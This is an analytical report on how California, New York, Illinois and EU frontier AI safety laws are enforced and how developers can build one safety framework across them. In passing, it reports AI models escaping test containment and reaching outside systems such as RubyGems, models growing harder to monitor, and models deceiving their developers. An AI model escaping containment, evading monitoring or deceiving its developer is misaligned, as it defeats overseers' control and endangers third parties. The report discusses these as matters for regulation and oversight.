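The state laws make it a violation for a large developer to break a promise in its safety framework. Previously, a company that did so risked embarrassment, but no AI safety law penalised it.

The first public allegation of this kind came in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "high" level of cyber capability in its framework. The group said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

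OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It was confident it had complied with SB 53.

A court would have to decide whether to follow the meaning OpenAI says it intended or the more natural reading of the passage it published. Developers would have a reason to write vaguely if ambiguity were a good defence, and a reason to promise less if courts always chose the strictest reading. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over this allegation or any other under SB 53.

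#### How the Code binds signatories

The Code requires signatories to follow their own frameworks too, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the AI Act itself. A signatory that departs from the Code therefore has to justify its conduct under Article 55. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Suppose a company promises in both its state and EU frameworks to have two outside laboratories test each new model for biological risk, but uses only one. In California, it has broken its framework, even if one laboratory was enough. In the EU, the AI Office would ask whether the risk assessment was still adequate. If the company had promised only one laboratory and that laboratory did poor work, the company could be in breach in the EU but not in California.

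### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and reports that the Commission sent the requests that week. Some coverage appeared later, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* on 1 September, probably because the news took time to spread.

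The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It also questioned some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security. Virkkunen did not name them. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months.

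The safety and security questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These topics closely follow the Code, so a company with a proper Model Report should already have had most of the answers, while one with only a polished public summary would have had much more work to do.

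The document was called a "simple request for information", though Mätzler remarks that it was not that simple. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to answer, even if its safety practices are excellent.

So far the requests have mainly led to more questions. By 9 October, German media were reporting that the Commission wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI (*KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The questions concerned the summer's incidents, in which models under test got into other organisations' systems. The AI Act's scientific panel, appointed in June, then added more questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and how they had since changed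 their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk notes that the Office also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

#### How strict has the Commission been?

The Commission's warnings have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

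A possible test case is an incident from May 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required. Although the duty to report already applied in May, the Commission would have difficulty fining OpenAI because its power to fine began only in August and the AI Office had promised signatories some leniency during the first year. The Commission would probably have a stronger case against a company that gave a false answer to one of its autumn requests.

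In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described growing criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Campaigners and researchers also asked for the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

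The Commission's decision to start with questions is reasonable, because it needs to establish what happened before it can decide what to require, and a court might overturn a hasty fine. But the approach works only if someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. The AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit shortly before enforcement began. It could examine a few companies thoroughly with that staff but would struggle to do so for every provider above the compute threshold.

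### How ready are the states?

It is hard to judge how actively California enforces SB 53 because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. More information should appear from 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries of incident reports, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. If the summaries show very few reports, it could mean that little has gone wrong or that companies are reading the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly.

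On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to EconoTimes, it will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. The unit was still hiring in November, so it may be small when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January.

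DIGIT itself can penalize only certain failures to register or pay, and the attorney general's office has to bring the larger cases. This division could cause delays if DIGIT notices a suspicious report but the ASSET Unit has to start its own investigation. But large developers fund DIGIT's work through their assessments, so it should be easier to expand than an office that depends entirely on the state budget. It is not yet clear how many staff DIGIT will have.

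### Whistleblowers

Regulators depend heavily on employees for evidence of hidden breaches. An outsider can see that a company has published no framework, but only an employee is likely to know that it skipped a test or rewrote an alarming result. The four laws protect these employees to very different degrees.

| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees in California who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
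| RAISE Act | No special protection | Not applicable |
| Illinois Act | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, the state agency, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to act |
| EU rules | Workers whose contracts are under EU law; signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate | AI Office, through an online tool, and other competent authorities |

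SB 53 specifically protects risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these staff report such concerns anonymously inside the company. Other employees in California are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

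This difference matters when a company does something dangerous but legal. Suppose a software engineer outside the safety team learns that the company never tested a new model for biological risk. If the company had promised this test in its framework, skipping it broke SB 53, and the general law protects the engineer for reporting it. Without that promise, there may be no breach to report. A member of the safety team could still report the danger under SB 53, but the engineer might have no protection.

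Illinois goes further, because its Act also amended the state's general whistleblower law to protect anyone who discloses a violation in good faith. The amendment does not list who may receive the information, so it may protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own. New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to tell staff about their rights or to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The specialised enforcement unit that New York created therefore lacks one of the most useful sources of evidence that California and Illinois have.

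Most leading developers are American, and many of their safety staff work in California under American contracts, which the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't cover. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the authorities to which employees can report a danger. An employee in San Francisco who uses the AI Office's online tool may therefore have to rely mainly on the company's promise under the Code not to retaliate. It would be safer for the employee to speak to a lawyer first, and perhaps to report to the state attorney general as well.

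### Are the penalties large enough?

The state penalties are probably too small to change a leading developer's conduct by themselves. A company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in more than €2 million an hour, so a $1 million penalty is less than half an hour's revenue. If the company expects a new model to bring in $2 billion a year, postponing its release for a week to repeat a safety test costs far more, about $38 million in revenue. A manager who looked only at the maximum penalty would release the model without repeating the test. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, the penalty is a larger share of revenue, but still only 0.2% of the annual total.

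The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, which could easily exceed what the company would save by weakening its security or skipping an evaluation. But companies will also consider how likely a fine is, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will impose one.

Losing access to the EU market could cost more than a fine. If the same company earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing all its models would cost it about €417 million a month, and the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine after about six weeks. The Commission will be reluctant to force a full withdrawal, because it would also hurt European businesses that depend on the models, and the American government might retaliate. A threat to restrict one dangerous feature or one model is more credible.

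#### Publicity, investors and lawsuits

Publicity already influences companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026 without waiting for a regulator to fine them. A company that is open about a failure can explain it in its own words and may keep its customers' trust. But this pressure works only when outsiders are likely to find out, and OpenAI's missing report on the May incident suggests companies can't be relied on to report everything. The state rules on publication and whistleblowers may therefore do more to change conduct than the penalties attached to them.

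A proven breach could also reduce a company's sales. A bank or hospital may hesitate to buy a model from a developer that a court found had lied about its safety tests, and investors will worry about the lost sales. If the company is publicly traded, investors who lost money might also sue over misleading statements about safety, and their claims could be worth much more than $1 million.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but people harmed by a model can still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence. If the developer's published framework promised a safeguard that the developer then left out, they could argue that the company itself had recognised the safeguard was necessary. They would still have to prove that its absence caused their injury, which may be difficult if several companies and a human attacker were involved.

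The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that manufacturers can argue under the directive that a product left their control against their will. If an AI model escapes from a test, he asks whether it should be enough for the company to say it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

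## How can a developer build one framework for all the laws?

A developer can run a single safety programme for all four laws, to the strictest standard that applies, because most of the duties require the same work: identifying risks, testing models, protecting weights and responding to incidents. The developer will still need to write up that work separately for each audience, because the AI Office expects a full, confidential account, while the states require a public one and can penalise a large developer for departing from it.

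### Combining the duties

The method has four steps.

1. **List every duty.** Give each one a row in a spreadsheet, recording who has the duty, what triggers it, the deadline, the required contents and the recipient. Split up any duty with several parts. The Code's rule on outside evaluation, for example, needs one row for tests before release, one for repeat tests and one for access after release.
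2. **Group the duties that the same work can meet.** A test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon can serve both the Code's risk assessment and the states' catastrophic risk assessments. The Code's external evaluation and Illinois's audit belong in different groups, because an evaluator tests the model while an auditor checks the company's records.
3. **Adopt the strictest version in each group.** Compare the laws separately on scope, deadline and level of detail.
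4. **Add the duties found in only one or two laws.** These include the audit, the disclosure statements and the notice to the European Commission.

The third step needs the most care, because no law is the strictest on every point. On incidents, for example, the Code covers more events and calls for fuller reports, but New York and Illinois usually set shorter deadlines. A developer that followed only one of them would fail to report some incidents or miss some deadlines.

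For a large frontier developer that has signed the Code and operates in all three states, the method gives the following result.

| Task | Law that sets the standard | What to add for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | The Code: four named risks and a search for others | States: murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting alone; a check of which risks could reach the casualty or damage threshold |
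| Evaluation | The Code: state-of-the-art tests, repeated after release | States: public thresholds for dangerous capabilities; summaries of internal-use assessments every three months |
| External review | The Code: independent evaluators before release, and normally every six months for the most capable models | States: a public statement of how far third parties took part |
| Security | The Code: a Security Goal and measures to meet it | States: protection against unauthorised changes to weights; cover for models that the Code exempts |
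| Incident response | The Code for the range of incidents and contents of reports; New York and Illinois for speed | States: a separate check against their definitions, including deception of the developer; a warning within 24 hours of imminent danger |
| Publication | New York: a framework "in detail" and transparency reports | EU: a full framework and Model Report for the AI Office; Illinois: machine-readable summaries |
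| Audit | Illinois: every year, by an independent third party | Nothing compulsory |
| Registration | No common standard | EU: a notice for each model above the threshold; New York and Illinois: disclosure statements and fees |

The table needs few separate entries for California and New York because New York rewrote its law to match California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital.

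METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy. METR built it mainly from the Code and marked which clauses come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from none of these. If a legislature amends one law, a company that keeps such labels can find the affected clauses quickly. When METR revised the text in November 2025 to cover SB 53, it added a section on internal-use reports but kept most of the structure it had taken from the Code.

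The template also gives an example of a measurable risk tier. In one version, a model reaches a dangerous tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would have to reach the third of RAND's five security levels before developing such a model. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with the laws and does not consider it state of the art. Since the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, a signatory can use the template as a checklist but can't just fill in the blanks.

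### How companies arrange their documents

Companies can arrange the results in three main ways. They can publish one framework for every law, keep a voluntary safety policy alongside a separate compliance document, or write a common core with an annex for each jurisdiction.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a single process for all the company's frontier models, without sorting the steps by law. It sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The April 2026 version added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks, to deal with significant harm before it becomes severe.

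xAI also has a single framework, but has changed which law it refers to. In the introduction to the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with SB 53. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) takes its terms and its list of four main risks from the Code.

Anthropic keeps two documents. Its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, whether or not the law requires it. The April 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), covers the company's recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and reports on the risks of its models, including external review of those reports.

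OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it announced a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to go with its voluntary Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework the company keeps for the EU. OpenAI now has at least three documents to keep consistent.

None of the four strictly uses a core document with annexes, though OpenAI's compliance document comes close. Most of it applies in both California and the EU, but some clauses, such as the rules for updating Model Reports, apply only in the EU. OpenAI also splits responsibility between two group companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk.

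| Company and document | Laws named | Harmful manipulation | Left out or left to another document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework and Responsible Scaling Policy | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | Covered in the compliance framework; no threshold in the voluntary policy | The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber offence either |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53, the AI Act and the Code; not New York or Illinois | Named as a risk, but the approach is "exploratory" and has no capability tiers | The full EU framework; the detailed incident plan; reporting deadlines |
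| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | None in the sections on scope and risk management | A form of misuse with a critical level but no lower, tracked one | Exactly when outside experts take part |
| xAI: Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | The Code, in its account of risks; SB 53 in the December 2025 version | One of four main risks, but the only one without its own section | The risk tiers; the detailed Security Goal |

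Most of these documents are weakest on manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for risks such as influence campaigns. That is plausible, since a campaign's effect depends on how many accounts spread it and who sees the messages. But the Code requires measurable capability tiers for all four named risks, and OpenAI publishes them for only three, leaving out manipulation. The public version is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more.

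xAI's framework shows the limits of borrowing. Two sentences on accepting risk match OpenAI's word for word, including a promise to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI sets out such tiers in its document, but xAI's sections on risk contain none. A reader therefore can't tell which result would lead xAI to hold back a model.

#### Which arrangement works best?

The strongest argument for one public framework is that everyone can see which text governs a company's decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision not to write a separate compliance document. The review also criticises the framework's thin section on governance, which doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This could matter under the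 Code, which requires signatories to define and document responsibility for systemic risk at every level, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

A separate voluntary policy lets a company try out ideas and promise more than the law requires without turning every promise into a legal duty. The disadvantage is that its most ambitious promises may be unenforceable. A voluntary policy can still have legal consequences, though. State law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a company could violate it by announcing a voluntary safeguard that it never intended to use. OpenAI's compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases, and a lawyer could argue that this makes the appendix part of the binding framework.

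A core document with an annex for each jurisdiction is probably the best choice for a developer that all four laws cover. The core would describe the risk process, testing and security, and each annex would contain that jurisdiction's definitions, deadlines and recipients. The developer could then add Illinois's audit without rewriting its chapter on biological risk. It should state clearly which annexes are part of its state frameworks, or it may accidentally make an EU commitment enforceable in California.

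### How good are the published frameworks?

The most detailed study is the one by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas:

- **Risk identification:** classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** stating how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds for risks and safeguards.
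- **Risk treatment:** preventing theft and misuse of models, checking that safeguards work and monitoring models after release.
- **Risk governance:** assigning decisions, independent oversight, auditing, safety culture and transparency.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if its coverage was moderately good and 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two more researchers then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

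| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
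| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best commitment on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Companies could improve most easily on governance. The median score there was 20%, but a company that combined the best commitments from all twelve would score 75%. Most companies didn't describe in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Both practices are common in other industries, so companies can adopt them without waiting for new research.

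Other gaps relate more directly to the Code. No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, although the Code requires signatories to search for risks beyond the four it names. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning, so an outsider couldn't predict how a company would respond to a worrying test result.

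These scores do not measure legal compliance. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, based on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. They did not map their criteria to the Code. They also assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its new compliance framework, which they considered less comprehensive. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

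The scores also depend on what a study counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind and Meta almost equal scores, but AI Lab Watch, which considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments on working out how a model could cause harm. Even a high score would not prove that a company's thresholds were sensible, because the researchers checked whether a framework included a process, not whether the process was any good.

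An earlier Oxford Martin study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), was more encouraging but addressed a different question. It compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, quoting relevant passages for each measure. A measure with a match was probably feasible, since at least one company had described something similar, but the matches don't show that any company followed all the measures. The final Code also differed from the draft.

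METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve had published one. Stelling and colleagues report that Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, was among those that had not.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the newest assessment, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the EU and US deadlines approached, but with "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The deadlines may therefore have led companies to expand their frameworks without adding many commitments.

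### Where one framework stops working

#### Different risks in one document

OpenAI handles the different risk lists by using the term "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. It classifies murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting alone as loss of control, so four headings cover both regimes.

This is convenient, but it may widen the developer's duties under state law. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to manage political manipulation. But if the developer promises in its California framework to monitor for election interference and then stops, the attorney general could argue that it has broken its framework. The developer could reply that only promises about catastrophic risk count, because that is the framework's purpose under the statute. To avoid the dispute, it could put its commitments on manipulation in an EU annex and specify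 that the annex is not part of its state framework.

A similar problem arises with decisions to release a model. The Code lets a company go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, while the state laws contain no such rule. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Yet OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. Because OpenAI uses the same framework to comply with California's law, California could try to enforce a condition that its legislature never imposed. The case would be difficult, since OpenAI largely decides what is acceptable.

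#### Public and confidential versions

A company is safer writing the public version first and then adding confidential detail for the AI Office, because the public text then contains everything the states require. If it writes the full EU framework first and publishes a redacted copy for the states, it can redact only for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity. It can't remove a passage on how it sets its thresholds just because the passage would be embarrassing.

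The public transparency report and the Model Report for the AI Office must also agree. If a company writes in its transparency report that outside evaluators had "full access" to a model, but says in its Model Report that they could use it only through the API, the public statement is probably misleading under state law. OpenAI treats the two reports as the same kind of document, but the AI Office and the public need different amounts of detail. One person should check every factual claim that appears in both.

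#### The Illinois audit

Illinois's auditor will check whether a large developer has followed its framework. If the developer uses one document for every law, the auditor may also have to check promises the developer made only to satisfy the Code. If the developer has broken one of those promises, the AI Office could learn of it from the published audit report.

Some of the Code's language, such as a promise to use "appropriate" evaluators, is also hard to audit. A company that expects an audit in 2028 should keep records from the day it adopts the framework of why it chose its evaluators and how much time it gave them, because it can't convincingly recreate those records later.

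#### Incidents

A company might want to simplify its incident procedure by promising to report every serious incident within 72 hours. For some critical infrastructure failures, that would be a day later than the Code allows. In California, where the legal deadline is 15 days, the state could enforce the company's 72-hour promise.

OpenAI uses a broad internal definition of a safety incident, investigates anything that meets it, and then checks whether any law requires a report. This works well for staff, who can start investigating before the lawyers have classified the incident. But in its public framework, OpenAI promises only to meet "the required deadlines". The public learns little from this, and New York may expect more detail starting in 2027.

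### Do binding promises lead companies to promise less?

Companies have a reason to promise less in their state frameworks. A developer that promises three outside evaluations and completes two has broken its framework, while a competitor that promises one and completes it has kept to its own, despite doing less testing. The Code reduces the competitor's advantage only if the AI Office is willing to tell the competitor that one evaluation was not enough.

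OpenAI's experience shows how a voluntary policy can become a legal risk. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the watchdog's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was based on the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document as its official California framework. OpenAI said it separated the two because the Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond current law and may use different definitions. The timing alone doesn't prove that the accusation also influenced the decision, but a similar accusation based only on the Preparedness Framework would now be harder to bring.

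Some developers also weakened their promises before the laws applied. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. SB 53 was still a bill, so xAI may have made the change more to keep selling a capable model than to avoid a penalty.

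Other changes go in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework recommended stronger security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. xAI expanded its two broad risk categories to four. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyber offence and manipulation, for which its voluntary policy sets no thresholds.

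The laws seem to be making companies cover more subjects in their frameworks while giving them a reason to avoid precise commitments. It is hard to tell how much the laws discourage precision, because many frameworks were already vague before anyone could enforce them. Illinois's audit may counteract this effect if auditors criticise promises they can't check.

A developer can limit its legal risk and still make specific commitments by promising actions it controls instead of results it can't guarantee. For example, it could promise to get two outside evaluations of each flagship model and, if it gets only one, to publish the reason before release.

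xAI's promise on security is a harder case. It lists state-sponsored attackers among those its security measures are meant to stop, which the Code does not expressly require. This is a useful aim, but xAI should explain which kinds of state attack it has in mind. Otherwise, if a foreign intelligence agency stole its weights, the attorney general might ask whether its measures had ever matched the promise.

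### A release from start to finish

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion in 2027 decides on Monday 10 January 2028 to train its first model above either compute threshold. It plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, start training on 1 March and release the model in the EU and the United States on 2 October. It has signed the Code.

| Date | What the company must do | Law |
|---|---|---|
| By 24 January 2028 | Notify the Commission that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | AI Act |
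| By 21 February | Adopt its Safety and Security Framework, if it sent the notice on 24 January; give the AI Office access within five business days | The Code |
| Before 1 March | File disclosure statements | New York, Illinois |
| 1 March | Publish its frontier AI framework as training begins | All three states |
| During training | Run lighter tests at planned points, such as each doubling of compute | The Code |
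| 30 May | Begin arranging yearly audits, if it has not already done so; the duty starts 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer | Illinois |
| About 1 June, then every three months | Send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | All three states |
| Before 2 October | Complete the full risk assessment and send the Model Report to the AI Office | The Code |
| By 2 October | Publish the transparency report | All three states |
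| By 21 February 2029 | Review the framework | The Code and all three states |
| By 1 March 2029 | Renew the disclosure statement | Illinois |
| By 2 April 2029 | Repeat the full assessment with external evaluators and update the Model Report, unless an exception applies | The Code |

The compliance team is busiest before training starts. Because its 2027 revenue already exceeds $500 million, the company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 March, seven months before it has a product to sell. If it waited until summer to write its framework, it would be late in all four jurisdictions.

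External evaluation will probably determine the rest of the schedule. If the company opens a public call for evaluators on 10 July and allows 20 business days, it can choose them by 4 August. Testing for another 20 business days would end on 1 September. The company would then have four weeks to fix any problems, test the new safeguards and finish both reports. A serious finding would probably delay the launch. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company could submit an interim report and have until 23 October to complete the full Model Report, but it could not postpone the transparency report this way.

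Incident reports can fall due outside this calendar. If the model deceived its developer in a reportable way during training, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would apply months before the launch. A material change to the framework would also start a new 30-day publication period in the states.

### What does compliance cost a large and a small developer?

A European start-up with a turnover of €80 million has trained one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It has the EU's systemic-risk duties but none under the state laws, because its model is below their threshold of 10^26 operations.

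The start-up can skip about half the timeline. It needs no disclosure statements, public framework for state law, transparency reports, quarterly summaries or Illinois audit. But it still has to do the most technically demanding work, which comes from EU law: evaluations, security, and a justified decision that the risks are acceptable.

Testing takes up a larger share of a small company's turnover. If each company assigns five people to test for each of the Code's four named risks for the recommended minimum of 20 business days, the work takes 4 × 5 × 20 = 400 person-days. At an assumed €1,500 a day, the internal tests would cost €600,000, and external tests of the same size would double that to €1.2 million. This is 1.5% of the start-up's turnover and 0.006% of the large laboratory's. If the state filings, fees and audit cost the large laboratory another €5 million, its total would be about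 0.03% of turnover.

These figures exclude computing power and security, which could easily cost more than the staff. They also exclude delay, which is probably the largest cost for a leading laboratory. Postponing a major release by even a week could cost several times as much as all the testing and state filings.

A single framework therefore saves the large laboratory some duplicated work but saves almost none for the start-up, which has only one set of rules to follow. The start-up may save more by using the exceptions in EU law. A model well behind the leading ones might be exempt from the systemic-risk duties altogether, or at least from the Code's requirements on security or external evaluation.

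## Can compliance with one law count as compliance with another?

Compliance with one law does not yet count as compliance with another, except in small ways. California, New York and Illinois each have a clause that could let a developer follow a US federal standard instead of some or all of the state's rules, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law for these states to recognise. The clauses don't cover EU law, and EU law gives no automatic credit for following a state law. A developer can reuse documents in the EU and the US, but each authority will check them against its own rules.

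### Federal substitutes in the state laws

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal text must have reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. If it stops meeting these conditions, the office must withdraw the designation.

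New York's clause is nearly the same, except that a developer that uses a federal substitute must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. California has no such rule, so its officials might never see some of the reports.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois's clause is broader. A federal standard could replace the whole Illinois Act, including the framework and the annual audit, but it would have to match more of the Act.

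| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | May designate a federal text | May designate a federal text | Must designate any that qualify |
| What the federal text must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, independent audits |
| What it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
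| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Required | Not required |

Under the audit condition, the Illinois General Assembly requires the federal audits to cover a developer's incident reporting as well as its risk assessments, although Illinois's own audit leaves out the section on incident reporting. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit exactly might therefore not qualify.

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report the same incidents as the state laws do, within five days. California could accept this, because its own deadline is 15 days, but New York and Illinois probably couldn't, because theirs is 72 hours. A 48-hour federal deadline would probably satisfy New York too. Illinois still couldn't accept the federal rule unless it also required audits.

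A developer has to declare that it will use a substitute, and from then on, failing to meet the federal standard is a breach of state law. A developer that opted into the 48-hour rule and reported on the fifth day would break California law, even though five days is well within California's ordinary deadline. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's overview of the Illinois Act, notes that the state's attorney general could end up enforcing federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce.

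None of the three states appears to have designated anything, and there is little they could designate. According to CSIS, an executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models. A federal guidance document could in principle qualify without a new act of Congress, but it would have to set proper standards for incident reporting.

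### Why following EU rules isn't enough

All three clauses cover only "federal" texts, which in an American statute means US government texts. The Code would have trouble qualifying even without that word, because most of its reporting deadlines are longer than New York's and Illinois's, and it usually doesn't cover a model's deception of its developer.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, came closer to mutual recognition. As introduced, it would have protected developers from liability for mass-casualty harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would normally have had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could instead have agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. Compliance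 with another state's substantially similar framework would also have counted.

The Illinois Act, as enacted, does not accept compliance with EU rules or another state's rules as compliance with its own. The bill had included an EU route, but a company could have agreed to be bound by EU rules and then broken them. Illinois officials would have depended on the AI Office to notice violations, because the most informative EU documents are confidential.

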